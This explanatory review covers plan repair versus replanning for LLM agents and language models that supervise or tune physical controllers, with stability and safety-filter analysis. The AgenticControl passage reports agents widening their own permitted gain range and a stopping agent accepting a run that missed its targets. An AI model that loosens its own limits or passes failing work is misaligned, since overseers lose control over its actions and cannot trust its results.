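Preserving more of a plan does not guarantee a successful repair. Local editing preserved as much as hierarchical repair but failed far more often on compound disruptions. A method that always returned the old itinerary would preserve 100% of it without repairing anything.

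Hierarchical repair preserved more of the plan than full replanning with Gemini even when compared on the same cases. On the 346 single disruptions that both methods repaired, hierarchical repair averaged 1.0 edits and full replanning averaged 6.8.

These two methods differ less clearly in success rate. In the 200 cases with compound disruptions, replanning with Gemini solved 186 and repair solved 178. Both succeeded on 167, so replanning alone solved 19 and repair alone solved 11, a split that could easily be due to chance. Both methods failed on only 3 cases, so a system with a reliable checker could try repair first and replan only if repair fails.

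Local editing used more tokens than full replanning. It used about 19,000 to 24,000 per single disruption and 35,000 to 68,000 per compound one, while full replanning used at most about 1,600. Hierarchical repair used no tokens and typically took about two seconds, but it reached its 300-second limit in 12 of the 200 compound cases.

Yuan and colleagues define the ideal revision as the valid itinerary with the fewest edits, but none of their methods searches for it. A full search that chose this itinerary would keep as much of the original trip as possible, so these results do not show that every full search has to discard a third of a trip.

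### A threshold for repairing, replanning or giving up

Tewari, who works at an investment firm, offers a mathematical model of this choice. Let $d$ be the *depth* of the damage, the share of the plan's $n$ remaining actions that the agent has to check again. The values of repairing, replanning and abandoning the goal are

$$U_R = V-\Delta(d)-c_R(d)-\sigma D_R(d), \qquad U_P = V-c_P-\sigma D_P, \qquad U_A=W.$$

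$V$ is the value of the best plan still available, and $\Delta$ is how far the repaired plan's value falls below $V$. $c_R$ and $c_P$ are the penalties for computing a repair and a new plan, and $D_R$ and $D_P$ are their distances from the old plan. $\sigma$ is the penalty per unit of distance, and $W$ is the value of the alternative, such as handing the problem to a person.

The model assumes that repair gets more expensive and less effective as damage deepens, while the value of a new plan stays the same. There is then a single depth at which the best choice changes. In Tewari's illustrative example, the best plan is worth 40 and abandoning the goal is worth 30. A new plan costs 3 to compute and has a distance of 24 from the old one. The formulas then give these policies:

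| Price per unit of distance | Repair if depth is below | If damage is deeper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | Replan |
| 0.10 | 47% | Replan |
| 0.25 | 65% | Replan |
| 0.30 | 69% | Abandon |

At a price of 0.30, the distance alone costs 7.2, so a new plan is worth only 29.8 and abandoning the goal is better.

The model also determines how much weight broken promises must carry for a repaired plan to be preferable to a new one with more on-time stops. Suppose a repaired delivery plan makes 17 stops on time and breaks three promises about arrival times, while a new plan makes 19 on time and breaks 13. The new plan gains two on-time stops but breaks ten more promises. If both plans take the same amount of computing, repair is better when each broken promise counts for more than 2/10 of an on-time stop.

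If computing a new plan takes no effort and changing plans carries no penalty, the best policy in the model is to replan after every disturbance. Tewari concludes that as language models reduce the effort of planning, designers will have to penalize agents explicitly for changing their plans. This conclusion assumes that replanning finds the best available plan. With DeepSeek, full replanning failed on about one in seven compound disruptions, so keeping a working plan can also protect against a failed replacement. An extension of the model allows for such failures.

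### How far one failure spreads

The depth of the damage depends on how the plan's actions depend on one another. If any of the $n$ actions is equally likely to fail, the average number that the agent has to check again, including the failed one, is

$$1+\frac{R}{n},$$

where $R$ is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through a chain.

In a plan of 12 actions that each depend on the one before, every pair is dependent, directly or indirectly, so $R$ is $12 \times 11/2 = 66$. The average is $1+66/12$, or 6.5 actions. If three vans instead each follow an independent chain of four actions, each chain has six dependent pairs, so $R$ is 18 and the average is $1+18/12$, or 2.5.

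These averages are 54% and 21% of the plan. In the earlier example, at a price of zero, that much damage would favor a new plan for the single chain and a repair for the three separate chains. Splitting work into independent parts therefore makes repair worthwhile more often.

The formula gives the number of actions to recheck, which can be much larger than the number that must change. For example, if a replacement flight arrives at the same time as the original, the hotel and museum bookings remain valid. In the travel experiment, one edit was usually enough to repair the plan after a single disruption, even though many parts of an itinerary depend on earlier ones.

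Finding the depth of the damage also takes work, so it is worth doing only if the answer could change the decision. In the example at a price of 0.10, suppose the damage is equally likely to cover 25% or 75% of the plan. Repair is worth 37.7 in the first case and 30.0 in the second, while a new plan is worth 34.6 in both. An agent that can't distinguish the cases should replan. Knowing the depth would let it repair in the first case and replan in the second, for an average of about 36.1, so the diagnosis is worth up to 1.5. It would be worth nothing if both possible depths were above the threshold, because the agent would replan either way.

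### Waiting, patching and rebuilding

Many small disruptions can occur while a plan is being carried out, and responding to each one may cause more trouble than it prevents. Suppose the van is running two minutes late and every customer's window still has ten minutes to spare. A new schedule would mean phoning the remaining customers, and another delay might soon make that schedule wrong too.

Tewari extends the model to repeated disruptions. In each round, the agent can continue, repair, replan or abandon the goal. Continuing costs more as the mismatch between plan and world grows, but every revision also has a cost, so the best policy is to tolerate small mismatches. Under a further condition on the costs, the best policy is also to revise once the mismatch reaches a threshold. Tewari calls this *commitment hysteresis*, because the agent keeps following a plan it would not choose if it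 were starting fresh and revision were free.

In 22 of 25 numerical tests, more frequent disruptions widened the range of mismatches that the agent should tolerate without revising its plan, because a repaired plan would not stay accurate for long.

Repairs also accumulate, and each one has to work around earlier ones. Tewari calls the resulting cost *patch debt*. Suppose a rebuild costs 3 units more than another repair, and each repair adds 0.1 units of cost in every later round. With ten rounds left and no further disruptions, a first repair adds 1 unit over the rest of the run, so repairing costs less than rebuilding. If the plan already has three repairs, a fourth would bring the debt to 4 units, so rebuilding costs less.

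This assumes that every repair adds to the debt, but a repair that simplifies the plan could reduce it. If the extra work caused by old patches levels off below the extra work of a rebuild, patching forever can be the best policy.

Tewari's evidence consists of proofs and computer calculations. The single-disruption model's claims held in about 1.6 million evaluations, and the repeated model behaved as predicted in 59 random set-ups. These checks support the mathematics but did not test a deployed agent. Tewari also compares the model with the travel results, without fitting any of its parameters to them. To use the thresholds, someone would first have to estimate how good repairs are at each depth and decide how heavily to penalize a broken commitment.

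### When less restricted revision works better

In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether protecting the rest of a plan leads to better revisions. Each plan divides a task among several AI agents and links each step to the results it needs. They damaged 200 correct plans in various ways to create 1,150 test cases, then gave GPT-4o, now an old model, an instruction for undoing the damage.

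For *global* revision, the model was given the whole plan and rewrote it. For *targeted* revision, it was given only a selected part to rewrite, and that part's connections to the rest of the plan had to stay the same. The team ran the revised plans for maths problems and checked the answers.

| Required change | Global revision | Targeted revision | Targeted, with whole plan visible |
|---|---|---|---|
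| Add a missing step | 86.0% | 12.8% | 37.8% |
| Correct a step's description | 86.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| Assign a different agent | 86.0% | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86.0% | 85.7% | 90.0% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76.0% | 2.0% | 40.0% |
| Average | 84.0% | 54.5% | 65.7% |

Targeted revision left every step outside the selected part unchanged. It worked well for changing a description but very badly for adding a step or merging parallel steps, which require new connections. Showing the model the whole plan helped with both of these edits, so missing context was part of the problem. Allowing it to change the connections as well did not help, and average accuracy fell to 50.6%.

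Global revision still preserved 97% to 100% of the steps outside the target, depending on the type of change, so it rarely broke other parts of the plan. Participants in a separate 13-person study had considered global feedback risky for that reason. Global revision also preserved more than full replanning did in the travel experiment, probably because GPT-4o saw the old plan and had a specific change to make.

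*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) provides less direct evidence that a plan may need to change after an agent has tried it. In the study, agents attempted 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding a shop's opening hours. After a failure, the agent could continue from its last successful step or make a new plan, based on what had happened so far.

With GPT-5 nano, the new plans resembled human-written plans less. The share of human steps with an exact match fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in PDDL. Yet the agents completed more of their subgoals and more tasks overall. A plan written before visiting a website may assume a button or filter that does not exist, and exploration can reveal this.

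The comparison does not measure how much a plan differs from the agent's own first plan. The lower match may also come partly from the instructions, which told agents continuing an old plan to list only the remaining steps, so completed steps could appear to be missing. The agents also got a second attempt, but the study did not compare this with a second attempt at the same plan. The result supports revising a plan after exploration, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from changing the plan.

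### A repair that preserves the mistake

Suppose the depot plans Monday's deliveries with Sunday's travel times. Each drive takes three minutes longer than planned, so the van is 15 minutes late by stop 5. Moving stop 5 to the end of the day saves about 15 minutes and puts the van back on schedule. This repair preserves 19 of 20 commitments, or 95%.

The delay then builds up again, and two more repairs postpone stops 10 and 15. Each looks as good as the first, but three customers are now waiting until the end of the day, and the plan still uses Sunday's times. The repairs were small because they only postponed late stops and didn't correct the times that caused the delay.

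Tewari's footprint formula could also miss this mistake if the list of dependencies includes only the stops, because moving one stop would then seem to fix the damage. Every remaining drive also depends on the table of travel times, so if the list includes that table, an error in it counts as affecting the whole remaining plan. Comparing the planned and actual times of the first few drives would probably reveal the problem before the second repair.

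The depot has to correct the times in the table first, because a complete rebuild using the same table would not help. It can then compare a repaired plan with a new one. The new plan might change the order of many stops but still reach most customers within the times they were promised, in which case counting the moved stops would overstate the disruption.

Plan distance also counts correcting a mistake and breaking a promise as equal changes. The penalty for a change should therefore depend on who relies on the commitment it alters. Changing the expected length of a drive may affect nobody, while changing a clinic's delivery time could disrupt its whole morning.

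A language model writing the new plan may repeat old mistakes because the old plan is in its prompt, as in the anchoring experiments by Zang and colleagues. The depot can request one plan from a prompt that contains the orders and corrected travel times but not the old plan. The simulator can then test both that plan and the repaired one and count how many promises each would break.

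## Stability when a language model steers a physical controller

Stability in control engineering, unlike plan stability, means that bounded disturbances produce bounded deviations. A gust of wind may push a stable aircraft off course, but only by a limited amount. This property matters when a language model's output moves a machine, because a collision can't be undone.

Suppose the delivery van has a chilled compartment. A thermostat adjusts the cooling continuously, and a language model occasionally sets the target temperature to suit the goods on board.

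### Input-to-state stability

Let $x$ be the gap between the compartment's temperature and its target, and $\dot x$ the gap's rate of change in degrees per hour. The thermostat closes the gap at rate 1, which means that a gap of 4 degrees shrinks at 4 degrees per hour and a gap of 1 degree at 1 degree per hour. Open doors and hot weather add a disturbance $d$, so

$$\dot x = -x + d.$$

If the disturbance never exceeds $D$ degrees per hour, the gap after $t$ hours is at most

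$$|x(t)| \le e^{-t}\,|x(0)| + D.$$

With an initial gap of 6 degrees and a disturbance of up to 0.5, the gap after three hours is at most 0.8 degrees, and the initial gap has almost no effect by then.

*Input-to-state stability* generalizes this. A system has it if

$$|x(t)| \le \beta(|x(0)|,t) + \gamma(\max|d|),$$

where $\beta$ fades to zero over time and $\gamma$ grows with the largest disturbance, starting from zero when there is none. Engineers usually prove it by finding a quantity, similar to stored energy, that falls whenever the deviation is large compared with the disturbance.

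### A slow supervisor over a fast controller

A language model takes seconds to reply, while many controllers must act within milliseconds. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys ways of combining the two and recommends using the model as a slow supervisor that sets targets, limits or *gains*, the numbers that determine how strongly a controller reacts. A fast controller with its own stability guarantee operates the physical system and keeps the last settings until new ones arrive.

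This arrangement lets engineers treat the model's faults as problems they already know from controllers that communicate over a network.

| Fault in the model | Known counterpart | Example in the van |
|---|---|---|
| Slow reply | Delay | The new target depends on an old temperature reading |
| Failed call | Lost message | The thermostat keeps the last target |
| Limited choice of output values | Rounding | The model sets 4 °C when 3.7 °C would be best |
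| Plausible but wrong output | Bounded disturbance | The target is 2 degrees too high |

To cover wrong outputs, Du and Chan write the model's setting as the ideal setting plus an error $\delta$. If the controller's command changes by at most $L$ units for each unit of change in the setting, the error in the command is

$$|\Delta u| \le L\,|\delta|.$$

A controller that is input-to-state stable against errors in its commands keeps the deviation below $\beta(|x(0)|,t) + \gamma(L\max|\delta|)$, where $\delta$ is the model's error and $L\max|\delta|$ is the disturbance that the controller must tolerate. Halving the model's largest error therefore halves this disturbance.

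Du and Chan call this a design template, not a theorem, because each system has to meet the assumptions in its own way. The hardest assumption to meet is a known bound on $\delta$. A model can be confident and wrong, so its confidence does not show how large its errors are. Their formulation also makes large errors unlikely but not impossible, so one may still occur over many calls.

A program can limit the error in a target by rejecting any target outside a fixed range. If a thermostat accepts only targets from 2 to 5 °C and the ideal target is in that range, the error in the target can't exceed 3 degrees. But Du and Chan found hardly any formal stability analyses of complete systems with a language model in the loop, and they call the lack of proofs the field's central open problem.

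### How long to wait between changes

Suppose the model may move the target by at most 2 degrees per call, a limit similar to an edit budget, and calls are $T$ hours apart. Leave out other disturbances. Just after a call, let the gap be $g_k$. The thermostat shrinks it to $e^{-T}g_k$ before the next call, which can add up to 2 degrees:

$$g_{k+1} \le e^{-T} g_k + 2.$$

If the gap starts at or below

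$$B = \frac{2}{1-e^{-T}},$$

it never exceeds $B$, because $e^{-T}B + 2$ is exactly $B$.

| Hours between calls | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.0 degrees |
| 1 | 3.2 degrees |
| 3 | 2.1 degrees |

If hourly calls always move the target by 2 degrees in the same direction, the gap just after each call grows from 2.0 to 2.7, 3.0 and 3.1 degrees, then levels off near 3.2. Waiting three hours between calls lets the thermostat almost catch up each time. Waiting longer barely reduces the gap further, since a single call can still open one of 2 degrees.

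A failed call does not weaken this bound, because the target does not change and the gap keeps shrinking. The failure can still cause harm in practice if the missing reply would have lowered the target for a new load of fish.

### Why the bound does not cover gains

A change of gain alters how the controller reacts to every later deviation, so a bounded error can have unbounded effects. Consider a process that moves away from its target by itself, such as a pendulum balancing upright, with

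$$\dot x = x - \theta x.$$

The ideal gain $\theta = 2$ gives $\dot x = -x$, and the deviation fades. If the model's error is $-1.5$, the gain is 0.5 and $\dot x = 0.5x$, so the deviation keeps doubling every 1.4 time units. Du and Chan's bound on the command doesn't apply because the error in the command is $|\delta|$ times the deviation, so there is no fixed $L$ unless something else already keeps the deviation small.

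Restricting the model to gains that are individually stable may not be enough either. Suppose the compartment has a front and a rear section, each with its own temperature error. In each step, setting A makes the front error twice the old rear error and clears the rear, while setting B does the reverse. Either setting alone removes all errors within two steps. But if the rear starts 1 degree off and the model alternates between A and B, the errors run

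$$(0,1) \to (2,0) \to (0,4) \to (8,0) \to \dots$$

and double at every step. Keeping each setting for at least two steps would solve the problem in this example. In general, engineers need either a proven minimum wait between switches or a single measure of deviation that falls under every setting. According to Du and Chan, mode switches triggered by language models remain largely unanalyzed.

### Wrong targets and safety filters

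A controller can track its target well even when the target is wrong. If the model sets 12 °C for food that must stay below 5 °C, a thermostat that works perfectly will still let the food spoil. The limit of 2 degrees per call only delays this, because small changes can add up to an unsafe target while the gap between the target and the actual temperature stays within its bound.

A *safety filter* checks each command just before the machine carries it out and changes it as little as possible to keep the system within stated limits. One common design uses a *control barrier function* $h$, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter allows only commands for which

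$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h.$$

For the compartment, $h$ could be 5 minus the temperature. With $\alpha = 1$, the compartment may warm by at most 2 degrees per hour at 3 °C, by 0.5 at 4.5 °C, and not at all at 5 °C. If the compartment is at 3 °C, a thermostat target of 12 °C would warm it at 9 degrees per hour, and the filter would cut this to 2.

This filter has no lower limit, so it would let the model freeze the lettuce. It also can't help if the compartment warms up when the cooling is already at full power. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a filter needs not only correct mathematics but also fresh measurements with justified error bounds, corrections that the machine can carry out, and a fallback if the calculation fails. *Runtime assurance* provides such a fallback by switching to a trusted backup controller when the system leaves its permitted operating range.

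Filters of this kind already run on real machines, though not necessarily with a language model. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies control barrier functions to an F-16 jet. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a filter modifies the commands of a walking program so that a four-legged robot can jump a 25-centimetre gap. The paper tested each filter in 1,000 simulated attempts. A filter that only avoided danger rarely completed the jump. One that also steered the robot toward the far side often got it there, but the robot could fail on landing. The paper's new filter also required the robot to remain safe after landing, and it succeeded significantly more often. A physical robot then made the jump.

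A proof about a simplified model, a guarantee against disturbances up to a given size, and a successful hardware test support different claims. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore advises against calling all three simply "safe".

### Letting a model tune the controller

In most experiments, the language model tunes a controller in simulation and does not act in the fast control loop itself. It usually chooses the gains for a PID controller, which reacts to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change.

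*AgenticControl* (Narimani and Emami, 2025) divides the work among several model agents. One proposes gains within a permitted range, a simulator tests them, and a second agent comments on the results. Others decide whether to stop, move the range or change the type of controller.

On a simulated inverted pendulum, the loop lowered the PID controller's mean squared error from 0.482 to 0.269 in 44 rounds but still missed its targets. It then switched to a controller that uses the pendulum's full state, which had an error of 0.2531 and overshot the target by 4.3%. A standard method that calculates the gains from a mathematical model had nearly the same error, 0.2529, but overshot by only 1.4%. The paper's abstract reports a 55% lower PID tracking error than a commercial tuning program, but the PID results in its table show a 41% reduction.

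The agents could relax their own limits. They moved the range for one gain from 2–5 to 7–9, and the final value was 8.5. This is useful for a search in simulation, but a real machine would need a program outside the model's control to enforce a fixed outer range. The stopping agent was also lenient, ending a run on a simulated motor although the result narrowly missed the targets for error and overshoot and took 3.8 seconds to settle instead of 3.

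In *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes Using Large Language Model Agents*, Shou, Hong and colleagues (2026) judge each tuning attempt against fixed criteria. The simulated process must settle within 5% of its target, overshoot by less than 15% and end with an error below 1%. On the first attempt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash met the criteria for 56.5% of 200 simulated processes and Qwen3.7-Plus for 71.0%. Feedback from failed attempts raised the success rates to between 75% and 89%, depending on the model and the type of process. Shou and colleagues say the results do not show that the method is ready for a real plant, because the tests left out actuator limits, measurement noise and errors in the process model.

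### Leaving the numbers to an optimizer

Language models have trouble choosing precise numbers, so in *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) use a conventional optimizer to choose them. The model writes a short control program, and software replaces every number in it with an adjustable parameter. The optimizer then tries 100 changes to those parameters in simulation, keeping the improvements. The best programs go into the model's next prompt.

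They compared this with a search in which the model also chose the numbers, with the same running time for both.

| Simulated task | Score, model chooses numbers | Score, optimizer chooses numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pendulum | 533 | 591 |
| Catch a ball in a cup | 575 | 755 |
| Two-legged running | 159 | 252 |
| Four-legged walking | 62 | 181 |
| Unitree A1 robot, walking backwards | 34 | 153 |

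On the last three tasks, the score is proportional to forward or backward speed. The Unitree robot's score corresponds to about 0.3 metres per second without the optimizer and 1.5 with it. The gains are large, but the language model had only 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might choose better numbers without the optimizer.

The programs are short enough to read, which helps people find mistakes. For example, the ball-catching program acts only if the distance between ball and cup is greater than −12.071. A distance is never negative, so the condition has no effect. The scores measure catching or speed and do not prove stability.

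Controller gains suggested by a language model can be a useful starting point even when they are inaccurate. *Numbers Beat Words* (2026) added random errors to the suggested gains before a numerical method refined them. Nine of ten runs reached the best region with typical errors of 10%, and seven of ten did with errors of either 25% or 50%. This tuning happens before the controller goes into service, so the model's slow replies don't delay the machine.

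### Tests on real machines

Arif and Rahim (2025), in *Agentic AI for Real-Time Adaptive PID Control of a Servo Motor*, let model agents adjust the gains of a PID controller while it ran a small motor. The controller ran 500 times per second, and the agents changed its gains through a separate program when the measured performance was poor enough. This reduced several measures of tracking error. The system kept the gains within a safe range and limited the motor voltage to ±8 volts. The voltage limit protects the motor but does not guarantee that it settles, since a badly tuned controller could keep swinging between +8 and −8 volts.

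Replacing the fast controller with a language model has worked less well. Shou and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Wen, Roberts and colleagues in which a language model failed to regulate a water tank directly. A model that adjusted the gains of a PID controller improved the controller's response under normal conditions, but the model's adjustments became irregular when the sensor readings drifted.

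In the most demanding recent hardware test, Oksanen (2026), in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 write the 253 weights of a small neural network that steers a tractor along a path. The language models' own weights stayed fixed. Each model had up to 25 simulated tests per task and couldn't run code.

The first task was to repair a network trained for a tractor with faster steering. On the new tractor, it failed on 352 of 512 unseen simulated paths. Multiplying all its gains by the same factor made the loop stable only for factors between about 1.1 and 2.5, and the best factor tested still left 170 failures, so the repair had to change the gains relative to one another. Astra's final version had no failures and Fable's had one. In another task, both models wrote working controllers into a network whose weights were all zero. A conventional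 random search failed every path on that task, even with 1,000 tests.

Simulated feedback was important for the repair. When Fable had to repair the network in one attempt without this feedback, only two of ten versions completed every path, and three were worse than the original. Fable correctly identified the slower steering as the cause in all ten replies, but often chose poor numbers to correct it.

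Oksanen also calculated that every final controller was stable for small deviations from straight driving. The calculation left out the limits on steering angle and speed, so it does not cover large deviations.

On November 12, 2026, the tractor drove a 2.8-kilometre path on a sloping field without anyone having to intervene. Eight controllers took turns, including the four that the models had written. They shared a record of past commands and the current steering angle, so the wheels did not jump at each switch. The language models had finished their work before the drive, so none of them changed settings while the tractor was moving.

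In the field, typical sideways errors ranged from 12.6 to 27.8 centimetres, with 18.5 for a standard steering method. The controller that Fable wrote from scratch had the largest error, although in simulation it had matched the standard method at 7 centimetres and beaten Fable's repaired network. The repaired network came within about a centimetre of the standard method in the field. Each controller drove only two lanes, so the ranking is uncertain. Oksanen attributes most of the error to the slope, which the simulation did not include. None of the controllers that the models wrote accumulates past errors to correct a steady sideways pull, so even a stable one can keep driving at a constant distance from its path.
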